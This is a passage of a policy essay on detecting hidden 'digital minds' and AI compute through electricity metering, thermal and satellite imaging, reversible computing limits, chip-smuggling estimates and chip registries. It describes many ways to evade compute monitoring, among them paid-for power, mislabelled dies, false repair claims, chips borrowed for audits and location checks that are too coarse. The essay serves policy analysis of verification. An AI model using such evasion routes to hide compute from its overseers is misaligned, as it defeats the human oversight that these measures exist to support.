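Measuring a smaller group of customers makes theft easier to detect, but measuring for longer would not help much, because a meter's bias does not average out over time. The average American household uses about 850 kWh a month, or 1.2 kW, so a transformer that serves 50 such homes supplies about 60 kW. If the percentage errors are the same as before, the combined error is about 0.5 kW, and a theft of 1 kW would trigger an alarm about 62% of the time. A country with 100 million homes would need two million such transformers, each with its own meter, and at a 5% false-alarm rate every round of checks would produce 100,000 false alarms. Even a genuine gap could come from a broken meter or a neighbour running an air conditioner on stolen electricity.

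### The customer who pays

A mind that runs on 1 kW of paid-for electricity adds 1 kW to both the supply and metered use, so it leaves no gap between them. The biggest difference between hidden mines and hidden minds is that a hidden mind's electricity may be paid for. In Malaysia, police have mostly been catching people who steal electricity, and miners who paid their bills would not have been committing the offence the police were investigating.

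Owners of minds would also have less reason than miners to steal electricity. At 15 cents per kWh, a low-estimate mind uses about $1,300 of electricity a year. That can wipe out a miner's profit, but someone who wants a mind to abuse, or a firm that sells the mind's work for a salary, could easily afford it. Most illegal miners in Iran already pose as industrial customers to get cheaper energy, the Tehran official told local media, and a feeder balance cannot expose them if their meters are accurate.

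The authority could look for suspicious bills instead. A low-estimate mind running day and night would nearly double the electricity use of an average American home, and half-hourly meter readings would show a constant extra load. But an electric car, a heated greenhouse or a large aquarium can add as much over a month. In a house with plain electric heaters, the mind might not raise the winter bill, because its heat would replace some of theirs.

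The high-estimate mind is easier to find in most places, but not in heavy industry. It would increase the electricity use of a 3 MW factory by a third, but that of a 100 MW steelworks by only 1%, which is less than a change in orders could cause.

| | 1 kW mind in a home | 1 MW mind in a 3 MW factory |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen power, 5 MW feeder | Invisible among errors of about 43 kW | A gap eight times the 125 kW threshold |
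| Paid-for power, same feeder | No gap | No gap |
| Effect on the customer's own use | Up by about 85% | Up by about 33% |
| Cooling air, if it warms by 10°C | 0.083 cubic metres a second | 83 cubic metres a second |

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, similarly expect coarse measurements of electricity use to catch only large violations of limits on AI. They note that an owner could defeat such monitoring by masking a data centre's energy use or putting the data centre inside a power plant, and could hide it from satellites by building it underground. An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, though, and a private power supply avoids the grid's meters but needs fuel deliveries or a large area of solar panels. These obstacles grow with the size of the site and are trivial for one that draws a single kilowatt.

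### What drones and satellites can resolve

A thermal camera measures a surface's temperature from the infrared radiation it emits. Suppose all the heat from a hidden computer left through a 100-square-metre roof, and the roof lost roughly 15 W per square metre for each degree it warmed in still weather. A low-estimate mind would warm the roof by about 0.7°C. A good camera can measure that, but houses on the same street differ by more because of their insulation and heating. A typical Malaysian mine, which uses 75 kW, would warm the same roof by 50°C, so miners have to blow most of the heat outside, where a drone may find the hot exhaust.

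Satellites are better suited to much larger sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, looks at data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. An analyst can identify their substations, backup generators and cooling towers in ordinary photographs with a resolution of 50 centimetres. The study draws on an Epoch AI project that estimates a data centre's power by counting its cooling equipment.

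For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, this method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Fan speeds can't be seen from orbit, so the estimate depends on typical industry values. The range is useful for judging roughly how fast an AI company is growing, but an uncertainty of 300 MW could hide 300,000 digital minds at the low estimate of 1 kW each, or 300 at the high estimate of 1 MW each.

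Images are more useful for checking particular statements about a known site. Khazna, a company building a 100 MW data centre in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had been offered permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

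Finding an unknown site is much harder. FAS warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known, and that smaller ones can sit in existing buildings with no distinctive features. When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, it estimated that the data centres it covered held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The other 85% was not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI had concentrated on the largest American sites. But the share was still modest, given that Epoch AI also used permits and company announcements and that the industry mostly publicises its buildings.

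Thermal satellites may help. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so each pixel covers about 12 square metres. FAS expects heat from the walls, roofs and chillers of data halls to be visible at that resolution, which could help show whether a building is operating. A house would fill about eight pixels, but even in a finer image, a temperature difference of 0.7°C would not be evidence of a digital mind.

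### The warrant requirement

Using drones like Malaysia's over American homes might be illegal. In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his house in Oregon. They pointed a thermal camera at the house for a few minutes from a car on the street and saw that the roof over the garage and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on this scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

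In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that scanning a home with a thermal camera was a search, which normally requires a warrant. The ruling applies when the government uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise learn only by going inside. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the camera might reveal at what hour "the lady of the house" takes her daily sauna and bath. The dissenters thought the agents had only measured heat that had already left the building, as a passer-by might notice snow melting faster on one roof than on the next.

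An American authority therefore could not scan 100 million homes to find suspicious ones. It would need other evidence before it could ask a judge for permission to use the camera. Congress could not change this with an ordinary law, because the ruling interprets the Constitution. But thermal cameras that attach to a phone are now cheap, so a future court might decide that they are in general public use.

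Electricity data may not offer a way around the ruling. In 2018 a federal appeals court relied on *Kyllo* to hold that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was also conducting a search when its public utility recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the city to continue because the purpose was to run the grid, not to find criminals, but warned that the answer might change if the police had easy access to the data. A programme that checked every household's readings for signs of a digital mind would have the purpose that worried the court.

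Businesses have less protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let environmental officials photograph a chemical plant from an aeroplane without a warrant, and the *Kyllo* majority treated that case as different because it did not involve a home. Inspectors would therefore have more legal freedom to look for 1 MW minds in factories than for 1 kW minds in houses.

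## Reversible computing and the lower limit on heat

Vaire Computing, a London start-up founded in 2021, has built a test chip for reversible computing, which reuses part of the chip's electricity instead of turning it all into heat. In principle, a reversible computer can give off as little heat per step as its owner likes if it runs slowly enough. Such chips might hide digital minds from thermal cameras and power meters. How much they would help a violator depends on how far ordinary chips can cut their heat before they reach a fixed lower limit.

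### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A bit in memory can be 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Total disorder cannot decrease, so the disorder that disappears from the bit has to reappear in its surroundings as heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

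kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, or 27°C, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 J.

Arithmetic erases bits too. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), an adder that computes 2 + 2 and keeps only the 4 loses the information that it added 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard as much as one bit per gate (the smallest unit of logic).

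One operation takes many gates. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800 transistors, while an H100 has about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. An assumption of 10,000 erased bits per operation lies between these. The low-estimate mind, at 10^15 operations a second, would then give off at least

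10^15 × 10^4 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 0.03 W.

The high-estimate mind needs a thousand times as many operations, so its minimum is about 30 W, not much more than the 20 W of a human brain.

### Ordinary chips would hide single minds first

No ordinary chip is likely to get down to 0.03 W. If only kT ln 2 of energy separated a 0 from a 1, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times that much energy, and chips also lose energy charging the wires between transistors. Their central estimate for the best possible ordinary chip is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times as efficient as an H100. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

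The table applies these limits to single minds and to the 250,000 hidden voters from the earlier election example. Today's figures include a share of the cooling, but the others cover only the chips.

| | Today | Best ordinary chips | Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-estimate mind | 1 kW | 3.4 W | 0.03 W |
| One high-estimate mind | 1 MW | 3.4 kW | 30 W |
| 250,000 low-estimate minds | 250 MW | 860 kW | 7 kW |
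| 250,000 high-estimate minds | 250 GW | 860 MW | 7 MW |

Heat and power searches would stop detecting single minds long before chips reached these limits. A mind at the low estimate already draws far less than the 125 kW threshold in the earlier power-line example. A mind at the high estimate would drop below that threshold once chips became eight times as efficient, which would take about six years if efficiency kept improving by 40% a year. After about 16 years at that rate, chips would reach the practical limit, and the same mind would draw about as much power as an electric oven.

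An emulated brain might need somewhat more power, because Ho and colleagues base their estimate on the wires inside the arithmetic units and leave out reads from main memory. They estimate that reading one bit from today's main memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 J. Reading 10^14 one-byte synapses once a second would take 4 kW, and reading them a thousand times a second would take 4 MW. Memory would therefore have to become more efficient along with the processors. Even so, a mind drawing 8 kW in a factory would be very hard to detect.

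Reversible computing therefore matters mainly for hiding large populations, especially of large minds, and isn't needed to hide one mind. On the best ordinary chips, 250,000 high-estimate minds would draw 860 MW, roughly the output of a large power station. To get that below 7 MW, the owner would have to avoid erasing most of the bits.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered whether a computer could keep all its information instead of erasing any, and concluded that this would not work. Storing 10,000 bits per operation, a digital mind at the low estimate of computing needs would fill the 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory in about 64 billionths of a second.

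His younger colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this in 1973. In his method, the computer runs a calculation forward, recording enough at each step to undo it. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing, and runs the calculation backward, which undoes the record step by step. At the end it holds only the original input and the answer.

Each gate has to be reversible for this to work. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible replacement, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores it to 0.

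Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation and needs enough memory for the record. In 1989 he showed how to save most of that memory by taking more steps. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 stages. A computer that stored the result of every stage would run about 2,000 stages, forward and backward, and hold up to 1,024 results at once. With Bennett's later method, it would clear intermediate results early and recompute them when needed, running 59,049 stages but never holding more than about 11 results.

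A mind also forgets things, and permanently erasing information releases at least the heat set by Landauer's limit. Even if a high-estimate mind overwrote all 100 terabytes of its synapses every second, the minimum heat would be only about two millionths of a watt. Nearly all the heat in the table's last column comes from scratch work that a reversible computer could undo.

Nobody knows whether running a mind's processes backward, to undo the work of the forward run, adds to the mind's experience. If it does, Bennett's first method could double the subjective time an inspector should count, and his second could multiply it by more than fifty.

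### Why slow circuits lose less

Today's chips lose far more energy as heat than Landauer's principle requires. According to Ho and colleagues, switching a single gate takes at least 10^-16 J, about 35,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Most of this loss comes from the way chips charge their wires and transistors.

A wire in a chip stores charge. To turn a 0 into a 1, an ordinary chip connects the wire directly to a supply at full voltage V. If the wire has capacitance C, the supply delivers energy CV². Half of this energy is stored in the wire, and the other half turns into heat as current flows through the circuit's resistance R. To turn the 1 back into a 0, the chip drains the wire to ground, and the stored half becomes heat too.

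An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually instead. If the rise takes a time t, much longer than RC, the current is only CV/t. Heat is current squared times resistance times time, so

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t).

If the rise takes twice as long, the circuit loses half as much energy per step. It also does half as many steps a second, so its power falls to a quarter.

The supply then lowers the voltage just as gradually and takes the stored energy back. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, explains that the charge needs a conducting path back to the supply, and that this path exists only if the circuit has undone its computation. Bennett's idea is therefore useful even in chips that operate far above Landauer's limit.

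### What Vaire has built

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began building such circuits in the 1990s. Saed Younis and Tom Knight produced the first fully adiabatic design for general-purpose logic in 1993, according to a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories (2022). Michael Frank, who joined the MIT group as a doctoral student in 1995, now works at Vaire. Interest faded around 2000 because the chips did not yet save energy in practice and ordinary chips were improving quickly.

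Vaire's first chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. Frank told Science News in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with such a power supply on board. The logic is simple, consisting of shift registers, which pass bits along a line, and adders, according to Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, in Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. The company used a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind the one used for AI accelerators.

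The 50% in Clarke's title came from simulations. By May 2025, Vaire said, based on initial tests of its components, that it could halve the electricity used for many computations (Kahn, 2025). When Vaire tested the chip that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detail, taken from a report in the trade publication *EE Times*. At 500 MHz, the chip had a recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy used in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. The share recovered is therefore

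1 − 1/(recovery factor),

which is 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. The adder's figure matches the 30% that Science News reported.

A factor of 1.41 is an achievement for the field but would help a violator only slightly. It would reduce the power draw of 250,000 low-estimate minds from 250 MW to about 177 MW, and ordinary chips improve by about as much in a year.

Vaire plans to raise the speed to 1 GHz, and Earley told Clarke that the second chip would focus more on the logic. But in April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described a small team with seed funding and a proof of concept. The articles that Vaire lists on its website, the latest from September 2026, do not include results from a second chip. The company hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples. eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss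 adiabatic reversible computing* reports that its long-run goal is an AI chip almost 4,000 times as energy-efficient as current silicon. That would cut the power used by the 250,000 high-estimate minds from 250 GW to about 63 MW, which is still as much as a large data centre uses.

*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compared small adiabatic circuits with ordinary ones in simulation, using a more modern process. The adiabatic circuits used as little as about a fifth of the energy, but only at reduced speeds.

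### Thirty years of test chips

The field's record supports the sceptics. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but no programme went on to make chips complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis suspects an "infinite loop" in which each project reaches the same milestone, meets the same objections and leaves them to the next project as acceptable risks. The objections include leakage currents, larger chips, lower throughput and poor design software.

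Leakage is especially a problem because it limits how slowly a chip can usefully run. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off. The longer each step takes, the more energy leaks, so below some speed, slowing the chip further increases the energy lost per step.

DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle has been the inductor, the coil that stores energy when it is not in the logic circuits. A coil's Q is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost per cycle. To lose only 1% per cycle, a coil needs a Q of about 630, but coils on ordinary chips typically have a Q of 10 or 20. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which have to be kept very cold. By his calculation, one layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a top AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

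DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But a 29% saving on an adder is still very far from a 99% saving on an AI accelerator, and nobody has shown that a company can get from one to the other. Over the next decade, ordinary efficiency gains are probably a bigger threat to verification than reversible computing.

### What would still give a reversible machine away

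Someone who obtained reversible accelerators would need a great many of them. The table shows what the owner of 250,000 low-estimate minds could do if each accelerator matched an H100's full speed and its heat output at that speed, with negligible leakage.

| | Accelerators | Power | Subjective years lived per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 250,000 | 250 MW | 250,000 |
| One-hundredth speed | 250,000 | 25 kW | 2,500 |
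| One-hundredth speed, with 100 times the accelerators | 25 million | 2.5 MW | 250,000 |

The last option keeps the minds at normal speed by splitting each one across 100 slow chips, which works only if the mind's computations can run in parallel. It also takes more chips than the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped by late 2025, which was about 20 million. Cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves floor space, but the owner still has to obtain them.

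The 25 kW option is more worrying. The power used by a population that large would not stand out on an ordinary power line, although each mind would experience less than four days per calendar year. Minds that slow would be much less useful to an owner who wants labour or a victim to torment. But an owner who wants 250,000 voters to reveal before an election might not care how little they had experienced, so a legal waiting period before new minds can vote could count subjective time instead of calendar time.

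Very cold machines would have another weakness. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) moved a tiny magnetic whirlpool back and forth between two positions, which can stand for 0 and 1, in a superconducting film at 4.2 K (−269°C). In the best case, each cycle used about four times the energy of Landauer's limit at that temperature. The experiment did not erase a bit, and they estimated the energy for erasure by simulation. The device was also slow, running at no more than 150,000 cycles a second, compared with 1.83 billion for an H100.

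Landauer's limit is about 71 times lower at 4.2 K than at room temperature, but refrigeration cancels that advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator would turn each joule of heat at 4.2 K into about 71 joules at room temperature (300/4.2), and real ones release considerably more. "Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics" (Amir, 2026) makes the same point about the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A laboratory refrigerator that removes 1 W at 4.2 K typically draws several kilowatts and has a noisy compressor, so a cold machine in a home could be more conspicuous than an H100.

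Error correction would add more to a reversible computer's hardware than to its heat. If an error changes a bit, the backward run no longer retraces the forward one, so the computer has to find the error, fix it and erase the record of it. For a high-estimate mind with one error in every million gate steps, erasing those records would take at least about 0.00003 W. But guarding against errors by running three copies of each circuit and taking a majority vote would require three times as many chips.

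The best time to detect a reversible computer may be when it is manufactured. A reversible accelerator would need unusual power supplies, special design software and perhaps hundreds of superconducting layers, and few factories could make one. While such chips are rare, an authority could ask every buyer how they plan to use them. Vaire's team believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. If that is right, questioning every buyer would become much harder, because reversible chips would be as ordinary as H100s are now.

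## AI chip smuggling: counting accelerators from factory to disposal

An authority can question every buyer of a chip only if it knows who the buyers are. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to control who gets the most advanced AI accelerators, and it generally requires a licence to ship them to China, but smugglers have still moved large numbers. This smuggling is the best real-world evidence of how many chips can leak from a supply chain that a powerful government is trying to monitor.

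### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89% of that. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse people associated with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore whose data centres seemed to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported.

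Epoch AI discounted these allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

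In China, dealers sell smuggled chips fairly openly because selling them is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000, and blending the two sets of simulations gives the final estimate of 660,000.

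The methods roughly agree, but both depend on quantities that nobody has measured. For the same known cases, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It compares this with an estimate of about 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that the data is patchy and probably unreliable.

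In the largest case, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, so where the rest went is less certain. A week before the plea, Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reported an arrest over another $300 million of servers, which prosecutors say went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

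At the working sizes, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run 660,000 low-estimate minds or 660 high-estimate minds. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the low-estimate minds would outnumber the 250,000 hidden voters who could overturn the election in the earlier example. The figure of 660 is probably too high, because each high-estimate mind needs about 1,000 H100-equivalents working closely together, and one Chinese dealer described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time.

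Applying these numbers to unlicensed digital minds assumes that violators could get chips as easily as Chinese buyers do. A society with a licensing scheme would have its own police looking for illegal chip sales, which China does not. But a violator inside that society might not need to smuggle chips across a border.

### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors look for losses like these with *material accountancy*, which means checking recorded stocks and flows against what is physically present. For each accounting period, they calculate

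material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

If nobody has lost, stolen or misrecorded anything, the result should be zero. With powders and liquids it almost never is, because every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year with a combined error of 1%, or 8 kg. With the same false-alarm and detection probabilities as in the power-line example, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 23 kg (2.93 × 8 kg) or more. A thief who took 22 grams a day could therefore collect a significant quantity within a year while the books looked normal.

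Accelerators come in whole units, so inspectors can count them exactly, and a single missing chip is a real discrepancy. Press reports on Megaspeed allow a rough version of the calculation. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. If Megaspeed started with none and had lawfully removed none, then

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

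chips are unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. The calculation doesn't reveal where they went. Some could have been in transit or in a warehouse, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Counting chips avoids measurement error but makes substitution easier. Inspectors can identify plutonium by its radiation, but an empty server casing looks like a full one, and anyone can put a false serial number on a weaker chip. Court records in American smuggling cases describe relabelled goods, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

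The maker could build a different secret key into each chip, which would prove the chip's identity better than a label does. The inspector would choose a random number, and the chip would sign it with its key. A copied label would be useless, because only the chip with the right key could produce the right signature.

Inspectors could test a random sample of a site's chips. By the IAEA's formula, if 100 of 100,000 chips are fakes, testing about 2,280 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip were fake, they would have to test 90,000 for the same chance, so it would be easier to have every chip sign automatically over a network. Checking what the chips had been running is a separate problem for declared data centres.

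### From silicon to scrap

An authority could keep these accounts for every organisation that handles an accelerator, from factory to disposal. The table lists what the authority might record at each step and how chips might go missing. Most entries are inferences from how the industry works, because the public evidence mainly concerns sale and resale.

| Step | Record | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
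| Fabrication | Silicon discs processed, test result for each die | The factory reports working dies as defective |
| Packaging | Memory used, serial numbers and keys issued | The plant assembles extra chips without registering them |
| Sale | Invoice, licence, shipping papers | A front company buys for a hidden customer |
| Installation | Site inventory, first signed reply from each chip | The owner moves the chips after an inspection |
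| Repair | Return form, identity of the replacement | The owner reports a working chip as broken and keeps it |
| Resale | Transfer of registration | The seller names a false buyer |
| Scrap | Certificate from a witness to the destruction | A recycler repairs the chip and sells it |

The accounts are weakest at fabrication, where chips are still almost a bulk material. A factory prints many copies of a chip, called dies, on each disc of silicon, and some fail. A factory that processes 10,000 discs with room for 60 large dies each makes 600,000 dies. By reporting a failure rate one percentage point too high, it could set aside 6,000 working dies, enough to run 6,000 digital minds by the low estimate or six by the high one. Inspectors could close this gap by counting every die, good or bad, and watching the factory destroy the failures.

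A chipmaker may also be wrong about who its customers are or what it is allowed to make for them. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI work, sometimes in violation of American rules. That is over six times the number of chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate (about 466,000), although some of the production was lawful and some processors use two dies. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering in chip production. They propose several layers of checks, some done by neutral third parties.

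Packaging allows an independent check on the number of accelerators made. A die becomes an accelerator only when a plant joins it to stacks of fast memory, and an H100 uses five. Anyone who secretly assembled 1,000 H100s would need 5,000 stacks, which would leave a gap in the memory makers' accounts as well. Old stockpiles weaken this check, and IFP reports that the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled both dies and memory before the American controls took effect.

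Most of the known losses happen after an apparently lawful sale. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in all four cases. A front company bought the hardware, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China. The suppliers' records would have shown no chips missing, because the suppliers had sold them legally. Investigators could find the diversion only by following the chips to the next owner.

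Small purchases are even harder to notice. C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, studied Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, often within large orders for other products. That many chips would hardly matter to a national AI programme, but they could run 56 digital minds if the low estimate of the computing power each mind needs is right.

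American officials have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments, according to Boston Global Forum's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once somebody unpacks the chips. Inspections at installation have a similar limit. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an installation check by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists all 2,400 chips as smuggled.

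False repair claims could let a smaller but steady number of chips go uncounted. If 5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 broke each year, owners would make about a million real claims. By adding 10,000 false ones, they could collect 10,000 replacements while keeping the working originals. Requiring owners to hand in the old chip for testing before they get a replacement would stop most of this.

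Resold chips pass to owners the manufacturer has never dealt with. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A registry could work like car registration and hold the seller responsible for an accelerator until the buyer confirms the transfer.

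### Registries and location checks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, proposes a registry in its November 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence. Governments would locate the AI chips in any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and consolidate them in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also monitor chip production to ensure that new chips went to those facilities. Consolidation makes stocktaking much easier because inspectors have fewer places to visit. Under a cap on minds, however, the exemption for smaller clusters would let any household or firm run up to 16 low-estimate minds without declaring the hardware.

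Where consolidation is impractical, the authority could check each chip's rough location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's signing key.

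Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough for export controls, which need to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but an authority looking for hidden minds would need to know the building. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, so someone could move a chip from a licensed data centre to a home across town and still pass the check.

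In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and infers their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the AI chips shipped by late 2025.

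The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that companies ship abroad. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, whose text they were expected to release soon, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

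The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

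The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts periodic on-site audits as one option. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require these audits to be random or at very short notice. An owner with missing chips who was warned of an audit could borrow some from another site for the day. To prevent that, inspectors would have to count the chips at several sites at once or verify each chip's identity.

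The act would also not cover chips that stay in the United States. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the country would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, compared with 4.6 million in China. An American cap on digital minds would need a registry that covered domestic chips too.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Tracking AI chips has an advantage over searching for them because nearly all of them come from a few known companies and factories, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed American-Chinese agreement on AI, points out. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that searches for hidden data centres become much less effective below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With a registry, the authority could notice if even one chip stopped responding, wherever it was hidden.

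A chip that stops responding may have been diverted, or it may have broken. If 5% of 20 million chips broke each year, about 2,700 would stop responding every day, and the authority would have to examine each one to rule out diversion. It would also need help from every government with chips on its territory. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that verifying who uses American chips is nearly impossible once they are in China. China is unlikely to help enforce rules meant to restrict it, and it has already denounced the American bills (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Governments might cooperate more in enforcing a shared cap on digital minds, but only if they wanted one.

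Tracking chips is probably the better first line of defence, especially against small digital minds, but it doesn't replace searching. A search can find chips that never entered the accounts, and the accounts can guide a search. If 5,000 H100s go missing from one company, investigators can look for about 5 MW of extra electricity demand. If all the accounts balance, an unexplained hot roof is more likely to have an innocent cause, such as a bakery's ovens.

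### What Plan A expects to miss

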